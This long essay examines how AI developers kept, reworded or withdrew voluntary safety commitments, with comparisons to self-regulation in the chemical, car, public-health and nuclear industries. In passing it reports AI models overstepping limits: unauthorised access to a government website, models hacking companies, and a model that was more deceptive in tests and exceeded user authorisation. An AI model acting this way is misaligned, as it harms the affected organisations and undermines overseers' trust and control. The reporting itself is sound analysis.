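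Anthropic has a stronger claim of this kind about security. Its old policy implied that it would eventually have to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, argues that the company had no plausible way to do this in time without something like a pause. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cites research from RAND, a think tank, which found that meeting the fifth of its security levels was "currently not possible". Outsiders can read that research, but according to GovAI, Anthropic's next step corresponded to level four, not level five. The difficulty was also foreseeable. Karnofsky writes that before he joined Anthropic, he already thought protection against states was unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon, but supported the goal anyway.

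The argument from competition is harder to test. Outsiders can gather evidence on whether Anthropic's competitors would continue, but they can only guess how others would respond to a pause and whether the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders. Google's claim that democracies should lead in AI is even harder to test, because it includes no reason why leading requires Google to work on weapons.

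Anthropic does well on timing, since it gave its reasons when it changed the policy and had warned readers that it might do something similar. GovAI traces the warning back to the policy's first version, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version broadened this to allow weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

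### Denying and justifying the same act

A company that justifies breaking a promise accepts that the promise applied, and it cannot consistently also claim that it did nothing the promise prohibited. It may fairly argue in the alternative, as lawyers do ("we didn't do it, but if we did, we had good reason"), if it says which is its main answer. But the two answers often rest on incompatible facts.

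OpenAI's explanations for editing its usage policy are in tension. It first called the new version more readable, which suggested that little of substance had changed, but its later explanation about national security work relied on a real change. Its position on GPT-5.3-Codex has a similar tension. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law with latest model release*, that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also that the wording was "ambiguous". If the wording was ambiguous, the Midas Project's reading was at least possible.

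Anthropic's defenders sometimes say that the promise to pause was always conditional, and sometimes that a pause would be a mistake. The escape clause only partly supports the first defense. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that the clause applied when a competitor passed a threshold first, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic be the first. Anthropic therefore has to rely on the second defense. Karnofsky mostly does, and he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

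### The case for revising promises

Karnofsky makes the best published case for letting developers change their commitments. He argues that a rigid promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted the future correctly, but gets in the way of doing the right thing if it predicted badly. In 2023, companies were guessing about models that did not yet exist and tests that nobody had designed.

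One mistaken assumption was that tests would clearly show when a model became dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last, and fears that a company that paused in the meantime would seem to be raising a false alarm.

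Rigid promises can also misdirect safety work. To meet its security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. He also warns that staff who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose. This may have happened at xAI, which had set a limit of 50 per cent on a test of how often its models lie. Gallagher reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent.

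Karnofsky's most troubling argument is that Anthropic's policy put pressure on its testing. The company knew that declaring a model past the next threshold would require a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

The reply is that a promise is most useful when keeping it goes against the company's interests, because a company doesn't need a promise to do what already suits it. Karnofsky's own account partly supports this. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without something like the old policy, which got busy teams across the company to work on a goal that many of them would otherwise have put off.

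People outside Anthropic also relied on the promise. In an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Hubinger answers that he was describing where the limits were, not promising that they would never move. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change early, but that a company should lose some trust when it breaks its word, even for good reasons.

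GovAI prefers an open withdrawal to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. That seems correct as a judgement about February 2026, but it does not excuse making the promise in such strong terms. Mowshowitz says a company should disclose when its commitment depends on what others do. The pressure on Anthropic's testers is a better reason to let outsiders judge the results than to remove the consequences.

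Uncertainty about the future does not excuse the developer in many of these cases. Google did not need to predict the course of AI research to disclose which governments had tested its model, nor did xAI to finish a document by a date it had set itself.

### Where the cases differ

The companies tend to defend themselves in different ways. OpenAI most often argues about wording, while Google has relied on its own definitions of "release" or "update". Anthropic has been more willing to withdraw a promise and argue that the change was right. xAI has often given no explanation.

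How developers responded depended partly on who had received the promise. A company can rewrite its own framework, but not a text it agreed with governments and other companies, and all the open withdrawals were from companies' own policies. None of the developers in the table announced that it was withdrawing from the White House or Seoul commitments. When critics accused them of breaking those commitments, they denied it or said nothing.

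Cost also matters. Google could name its testers in one email, but a pause or a longer testing period can delay a product worth billions, and developers withdrew or failed to keep several of these costlier promises. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard safety policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate the lost returns. But developers sometimes accept large costs. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI added the monitoring after a serious incident, when going without it had also become expensive.

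Commitments with fixed dates were the easiest to judge, and developers made the fewest excuses for missing them. xAI did in August what it had committed to do by February 2025, and it does not seem to have claimed that it met the deadline. Altman set no date for giving evaluators employee-like access, so OpenAI can indefinitely describe its limited programme as a first phase.

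## How voluntary codes fared in other industries

AI developers made most of their promises after 2023, so there has been little time to measure their effects. Other industries adopted voluntary codes much earlier, and researchers have studied what companies did under them. The table gives the terms of four codes.

| Code | What companies promised | Who checked | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
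| Responsible Care, US chemical industry, 1989 | Continuous improvement on the environment, health and safety | The companies themselves, until outside certification became mandatory in 2005 | Expulsion, which the association did not use in the first decade |
| European carmakers' commitment, 1998 | Average new-car emissions of 140 g of CO2 per km by 2008 | The European Commission and the carmakers' association | None for any one company, though legislation was possible |
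| Public Health Responsibility Deal, England, 2011 | Pledges on alcohol, food, exercise and health at work | The companies reported on themselves | None that was clear |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), US | Safer nuclear plants | INPO | INPO could inform the regulator, which could shut a plant |

### Who joins a code, and what they do afterwards

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes two ways a code without penalties can go wrong. The first is adverse selection. Companies with poor records have more to gain from appearing responsible than companies with clean ones, so the code attracts the companies that least deserve the credit for joining. The second is moral hazard, where a company makes less effort after joining because outsiders put less pressure on it. Moral hazard is often called free riding, although *The Prospects for Industry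 Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) uses that term mainly for companies that stay out of a code and still benefit when the industry's reputation improves.

More optimistic scholars expect members to improve even without formal penalties, because falling behind their peers is embarrassing, managers absorb new values, and companies exchange practical advice. Researchers can test the two views by checking whether members improve faster or more slowly than similar companies outside the code.

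### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a single company's accident damaged the reputation of all of them. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

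Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to have certain procedures and specialist staff, but decided for themselves how far to cut pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Each year companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. A member of the association's board described its approach to slow members as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

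King and Lenox measured the results using the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which US factories must report their emissions. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they estimated for a plant with its number of employees and products, and counted plants that emitted more than this as dirtier than their peers.

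The results showed adverse selection. Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and so were companies in dirtier sectors. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. But this test relied on the fairly few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

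Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began improving faster. Without non-members for comparison, the code would have looked like a success. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped more outside the association than inside it, by turning critics' attention to non-members.

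Companies choose whether to join a voluntary code, so members may differ from non-members in other ways that affect pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) corrects for this by using factors that influence whether a company joins but not how much a particular plant pollutes. An earlier draft gives the example of the chemical company Dow. If a Dow plant in New Jersey comes under local pressure to clean up, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and if Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly reduce pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from membership.

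The published study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the code. The draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no average effect in most analyses and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in a few. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

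### Fewer accidents, and the effect of outside checks

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100. Even on the lower estimate, members saved $180 million a year.

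Responsible Care may have worked better on accidents than on routine emissions because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm other people. That would fit King and Lenox's expectation that sharing good practice helps most when companies also benefit from the improvements they make.

The code also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its system of self-regulation. Companies could therefore gain from the code even if they did not pollute less.

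The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to Lenox's research by saying it had replaced the codes he studied with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member also needed outside certification, which addressed the problem of companies grading themselves.

Two studies compared members with non-members before and after the change to third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Certification may have had benefits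 too small for these studies to detect. Another possible explanation is that auditors who certify a management system check only whether a company has the right procedures, which it can have without polluting less.

### The carmakers' missed target

In 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) committed to reduce average emissions from new cars to 140 g of CO2 per km by 2008, according to the law that later replaced the commitment (European Union, 2009). The target was about 25 per cent below the 1995 level, and Japanese and Korean manufacturers accepted the same target for 2009.

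The European Commission and ACEA monitored progress together, and the Commission published a report every year, according to DieselNet's page on the ACEA agreements. The European carmakers slightly beat their interim 2003 target of 165 to 170 g, with an average of 163.7 g.

Progress then slowed, and by 2006 the average had fallen by only another 3 g. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) gives ACEA's average for 2008 as 153.3 g, so the carmakers missed their target by 13.3 g and achieved roughly 70 per cent of the cut they had promised. In earlier years the Commission had applied a 0.7 per cent correction for a change in the test procedure, but that changes the average by only about 1 g.

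The promise was weak partly because it applied to the average of all the companies' cars. ICCT, a research group on clean transport, notes that the commitment set no binding share of the work for each manufacturer. A company that made heavy, powerful cars could leave others to bring the average down without breaking any promise of its own.

The promise did not cause all the progress either. Emissions fell faster in 2008 than in any earlier year of the Commission's monitoring. In *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), the campaign group Transport & Environment attributes the fuel-saving technology that carmakers introduced in 2008 to impending regulation, record oil prices and new taxes on cars' emissions. Carmakers also got closer to the target by selling more diesels, which emitted less CO2 per km than petrol cars. Diesel's share of new cars rose from 31 per cent in 2000 to 51 per cent in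 2008, and DieselNet considers the commitments an important cause of the shift.

According to Transport & Environment, it was clear by 2006 that the carmakers would fail, and this led to binding targets. The new law set an average of 130 g and applied to each manufacturer. It covered 65 per cent of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015, as the IEA's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars* sets out. If governments would otherwise have acted in 1998, the voluntary promise delayed regulation by a decade. But it also gave governments an agreed unit of measurement and years of public data, so the carmakers could hardly dispute that they had failed.

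### Pledges to do what companies were already doing

Under England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, companies could keep their pledges without changing much. The government launched the scheme in 2011, hoping for "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Eventually 776 organisations joined. They chose pledges from lists on alcohol, food, physical activity and health at work, submitted plans for carrying them out, and agreed to report each year.

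Industry had a large part in writing the lists of pledges. In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) report that 16 of the 21 people in the group overseeing the scheme represented major companies or trade bodies, as did 11 of the 15 in the alcohol network. The pledges mostly offered consumers information. They left out measures better supported by evidence, such as changing prices or restricting marketing.

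Some pledges were nevertheless specific. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* quotes one to put unit content, health guidelines and a pregnancy warning on more than 80 per cent of alcohol products on shelves by December 2013. Anyone could have checked this by visiting shops, but labels do little to change how much people drink. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol agreement, objecting to its weak measures, the industry's conflicts of interest and the lack of clarity about enforcement.

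Knai and colleagues looked at what companies reported doing and judged whether the scheme had probably prompted it. They could not measure the scheme's effect on health directly, because they had no figures from before it began and no similar population outside it. They credited the scheme with 11 per cent of the actions on alcohol, 15 per cent on physical activity and 7 per cent on health at work. On food, they thought it might have encouraged 26 per cent. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement, but people inside the companies said much the same. One told them that "the pledges we took were ones we were already delivering".

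The same question is worth asking about AI pledges, as with Meta's rule on political advertisements, which was older than the Munich accord.

### INPO and the regulator behind it

The usual example of a voluntary code that worked is that of INPO, the US nuclear operators' own safety body. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail in 1994, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

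INPO could punish an operator that ignored its standards by reporting it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which could then inspect the plant. INPO shared its assessments with the regulator twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The threat of being reported gave operators a reason to keep following the standards after they joined.

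Peer pressure alone would probably not have been enough. The chemical association also tried to embarrass laggards, including at closed meetings of chief executives, and considered this its most effective form of pressure. Its members still improved no faster than other companies.

Adverse selection is less of a problem in an industry like nuclear power. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that when a few companies dominate an industry, almost all of them tend to adopt a code at the same time. The code then can't attract mainly the worst companies. But researchers also have few non-members for comparison, so the evidence for INPO's success is weaker than its reputation suggests. Nuclear plants might have become safer anyway, through government regulation or better engineering.

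Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' environmental programmes, using data on more than 4,000 US companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. For at least one programme, dirtier companies were more likely to join, while for another, cleaner companies were. The programmes that didn't disproportionately attract dirtier companies had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsions were the reason, but the finding fits what happened at INPO.

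In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed the features that successful codes share: pressure from governments or campaign groups, impartial evaluation (often by third parties), and a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care eventually added outside checks without any measurable improvement, so a code may need several of these features at once.

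Research has not settled whether voluntary pollution programmes work in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some economists find them quite effective and others find them useless or even harmful.

### What carries over to AI

Like nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few, so almost all of them could join a code, and outsiders would quickly notice any that had not. Like chemical companies, they also share a reputation. The advocacy groups that sued in November 2026, for example, named several developers together. A careful developer therefore has a reason to want its competitors to be careful too.

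Competition makes the comparison with nuclear power less encouraging. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators, so a company that spent more on safety had less to fear from its competitors. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers within weeks, and Anthropic cited its competitors' behaviour as its main reason for dropping the promise to pause. The carmakers' experience suggests that a joint target would not solve this problem unless each company had its own share of the work.

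AI companies would also have trouble punishing each other. King and Lenox explain that antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose, because companies could also use such agreements to raise prices or shut out rivals. Developers that agreed to slow down, and to penalise anyone who did not, might face the same objection.

There is also no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because US law required chemical plants to report their emissions, and they warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers choose most of their own tests and set their own thresholds, so their results are hard to compare.

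This obstacle affects some AI promises more than others. Indicator could count how many AI-made posts each platform labelled, and a regulator could publish that percentage every year, as the Commission did with car emissions. Promises to prevent catastrophes are much harder to judge by results. King and Lenox make the same point about chemical accidents, which are so rare that a company's accident record is a poor measure of its safety. To check such promises, inspectors would have to examine a developer's precautions rather than wait for a disaster.

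The speed of AI development would make inspection harder. Grams of CO2 were as valid a measure in 2008 as in 1998, but a test that challenges one AI model may be too easy for its successor. Researchers took years to establish that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution, and an AI developer may release several models in that time. A code for AI would therefore need a shared forum for changing its rules, as King recommends. At present, each developer revises its own safety framework.

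AI developers also have less to fear from a regulator than INPO's members did. A bad INPO assessment could lead to a shutdown, whereas UK AISI depends on companies to give it their models, and the fines under SB 53 are small for a large developer. The certification studies suggest that inviting outside assessors, as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to do, may not be enough.

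## What the record says about self-regulation

Nobody has data on AI developers comparable to the emissions figures King and Lenox had for chemical plants. The closest equivalent comes from Wang and colleagues, who checked each company against the White House commitments.

### Scores for sixteen companies

The researchers scored all sixteen signatories on the study's 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 scores. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so news reports could not affect the scores.

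The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13. Companies did worst on securing their model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven companies at zero. The study's results section gives that average as 23 per cent, because its table gives Palantir full marks while its text lists Palantir among the eleven.

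A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that guards its weights closely but publishes no evidence of it gets the same score as one that did nothing. Secrecy doesn't explain all the zeros, though, since at least one company publicly met each of the security indicators.

The commitment to report publicly is different, because a company that publishes nothing has not kept it. The average score on this commitment was 64 per cent. Only five of the sixteen companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven may still have kept the commitment, because it covered only new models above a certain level of ability, and they may not have released any.

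A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse material. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming in the year it compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a week. The indicators cover whether a company tests its models and for which dangers, but not how long it tests them.

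Every indicator also counts equally. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which helps them market the models, and this counted as much towards their scores as a programme to stop employees from stealing weights. So the average score of 53 per cent does not mean that companies kept about half of their promises.

### Weakened promises to pause

Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before several of the largest changes to safety frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold.

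Some changes were more serious than others. Anthropic had promised to stop, and now promises to consider stopping, depending on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The charge against OpenAI is weaker. Its framework lets it relax safeguards in response to a competitor only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain stricter than the competitor's. The framework still calls for a halt to development when a model reaches the Critical level without adequate safeguards.

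The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason to treat its letter grades with caution, but it matters less for this finding because anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new ones.

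In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, their support depended on several well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of the three offered to stop first, which is what a promise to pause unilaterally had meant.

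### Why a list of breaches gives no rate

To judge from these withdrawals and the known breaches whether developers keep their word, we also need to know how many promises they had a chance to break and how much they had to give up to keep them.

A reliable company might keep 90 per cent of its promises, whether they are easy or hard to keep. A weak company might also keep 90 per cent of its easy promises, such as publishing a set of principles, but only 40 per cent of its hard ones, such as delaying a launch. An observer could not tell the two apart from the easy promises they kept, however many there were, because both companies keep them equally often.

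Costly promises do help to tell a weak company from a reliable one. The weak company breaks 60 per cent of them and the reliable company 10 per cent, so each breach makes the odds that a company is weak 6 times higher. The weak company keeps 40 per cent and the reliable one 90 per cent, so each kept promise divides those odds by 2.25. Three breaches in five costly promises therefore multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 ÷ (2.25 × 2.25), or about 43. The table shows what happens when the same three breaches come from a longer list of promises.

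| Costly promises made | Broken | Kept | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Weak, by about 43 to 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | Weak, by less than 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | Reliable, by less than 2 to 1 |
| 30 | 3 | 27 | Reliable, by about 15 million to 1 |

The last figure is only illustrative, since real companies do not fall into exactly two kinds. But a newspaper could run the same three stories about all four companies, and a reader who saw only those stories could not tell the companies apart.

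The observer's starting point matters too. After three breaches in five, someone who began by thinking that one company in ten was weak would put the chance that this one is weak at about 83 per cent. Someone who began with even odds would put it at about 98 per cent.

The calculation also treats each promise as a separate test, but one decision can affect several promises. OpenAI's hurry to launch GPT-4o led to complaints about the short tests, the missing Scorecard and the late report. Counting these as three separate failures would exaggerate what one rushed launch shows. An observer must also decide which promises are hard to keep before looking at the results. If people call a promise hard to keep because a company broke it, almost any company will look weak.

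A single percentage for all promises can instead make a weak company look almost as good as a reliable one. A weak company that made 95 promises that were easy to keep and 5 that were hard would keep about 88 of the hundred, while a reliable company would keep 90. This is another reason not to read the White House scores as a measure of character.

Nobody has counted how many hard-to-keep promises AI developers have made and then had to act on. The Seoul deadline does allow a failure rate to be calculated for one promise, because all the signatories owed the same document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, or 40 per cent, had failed to publish a framework. That is a poor result for a promise that was fairly easy to keep. It is weak evidence of whether a leading developer would hold back a valuable model,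 partly because the largest American developers were not among the eight.

### What outsiders see, and what they miss

Even careful outsiders would struggle to fill in a table like the one above, because they do not see a random sample of promises. Journalists have little reason to report that a company published its safety report on time. Suppose a reliable company keeps 27 of 30 costly promises, and the press covers all three breaches but only two of the promises it kept. Readers will see three breaches in five promises and conclude that the company is unreliable.

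Secrecy favours companies, because a developer that skips a test and tells no one keeps a clean record. Several incidents from 2026 show how long developers can take to disclose a problem, though not all of them were broken promises. An OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website in June. Australia learned of it in September, from an email to a public mailbox, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

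Vague wording helps companies too. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, pointed out that a company "arguably complies" with the White House commitment even if its scheme for rewarding people who report flaws excludes many problems with models. He said in 2024 that OpenAI's scheme excluded issues with its models. Later that year, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment. OpenAI may have improved the scheme by then, or the two assessments may have used different standards.

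Openness can make a company look worse than its competitors. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and announced in July 2026 that Claude had hacked three organisations. A company that had not reviewed its test runs would have had nothing to announce. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that a developer with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes than one with many.

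Withdrawals distort the count most, because they remove the promises that would have been most informative. A weak company with ten costly promises would expect to break six. If it foresaw which six and withdrew them in time, it would keep all four that remained, and the calculation would favour "reliable" by about 26 to 1. Some withdrawals are also easy to miss, since the same study of frameworks found that several developers had apparently weakened commitments without explaining why. A public register could prevent this distortion if it kept every promise listed, with dates, even after the company had dropped it.

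### Restraint that cost something

Promises that developers kept to their own disadvantage are the hardest part of the record to find, but some exist. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the company was then closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Dario Amodei nevertheless delayed the release for more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded the model was less capable than it had feared.

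Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model at ASL-3, and the company kept that commitment by delaying Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find out whether it had reached that level. The delay was short, though Amodei called the decision painful. A year later, Anthropic kept a much more expensive commitment when it lost its defence contract over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

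OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. On 28 September 2026 the company said it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it was also more deceptive in tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

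Scrapping the release must have hurt OpenAI somewhat, although Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that the company had added two other models to the GPT-6 range the week before and said more would follow soon. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers do not want software that misreports its own work.

In the reported statements, Jain referred to the company's own high standard for models it ships to users and did not cite a published rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its limits on whether a model could cause severe harm, not on how often it misleads a customer about a finished task. The decision therefore looks new, though it might also have fulfilled a promise if OpenAI had rated the model High or Critical for cybersecurity. At those ratings, the framework requires safeguards against a model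 that acts against its developer's intentions.

Anthropic's delay is clearer. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

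Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, partly supports him. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress equals roughly three months at the old pace. Investors seemed unworried, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though other news may have moved the price.

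No earlier promise appears to have required the delay. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, and Amodei listed the delay among the steps the company "has taken on its own". Anthropic had held back a model once before without having promised to. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company delayed the first Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was.

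Fresh decisions like these count against the claim that developers always put speed first, but they are much weaker evidence that promises work. A company that stops because it thinks stopping is right can start again when it changes its mind, and the public has no commitment to hold it to. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started training in November.

### Three views of self-regulation

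Some researchers think that self-regulation has failed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the problem to the design of self-regulation, in which developers define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and revise their commitments unilaterally. It rates voluntary commitments as the weakest in design of the arrangements it examines. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Future of Life Institute reviewer, said in July 2026 that companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

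OpenAI's decision two months later is a counterexample to Russell's claim, at least for one model. But it doesn't rebut the argument about design, because OpenAI set the standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran the tests and judged the results, and could have judged them differently.

Others see voluntary commitments as a useful step towards law. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the White House commitments were a good start, because companies could agree to them quickly and they gave policymakers prototypes of future rules. Chris Painter of METR warned that voluntary testing would not be enough forever and that "external assessments with teeth" would have to follow. SB 53 is good evidence for this view, because it requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of framework that some had already written voluntarily.

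Amodei now makes a similar case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In November he proposed mandatory testing and a law to block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. The proposed law closely resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would also bind competitors. This is consistent with the company's argument that stopping alone achieves little, but in the meantime the public has neither the promise nor the law.

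There are two good objections to treating voluntary commitments as a step towards law. A promise can delay regulation by making it seem unnecessary, as may have happened with European carmakers. Companies that helped write the voluntary rules may also shape the binding ones to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to Amodei's plan partly because rules that only large developers can afford to follow would protect those developers from competition.

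A third group thinks voluntary commitments can work if outsiders can verify them. Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They suggest companies could report on each commitment six months after making it, including whether they did anything they would not have done anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at the leading developers.

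AI developers have rarely met this condition, so there is little evidence on whether verification would make them keep promises that go against their interests. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after the company had used it widely in-house, too late to influence that use. METR's review of Anthropic is more encouraging because Anthropic let outsiders examine its data and interview its staff, and they published a finding that could worry the public.

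In the chemical industry, outside certification brought no measurable improvement, perhaps because auditors checked procedures rather than results. An AI assessor would need access to the model and the freedom to publish unfavorable conclusions before the model is released. The main test will come when an assessor objects to a valuable model and the developer has to decide publicly whether to release it anyway.
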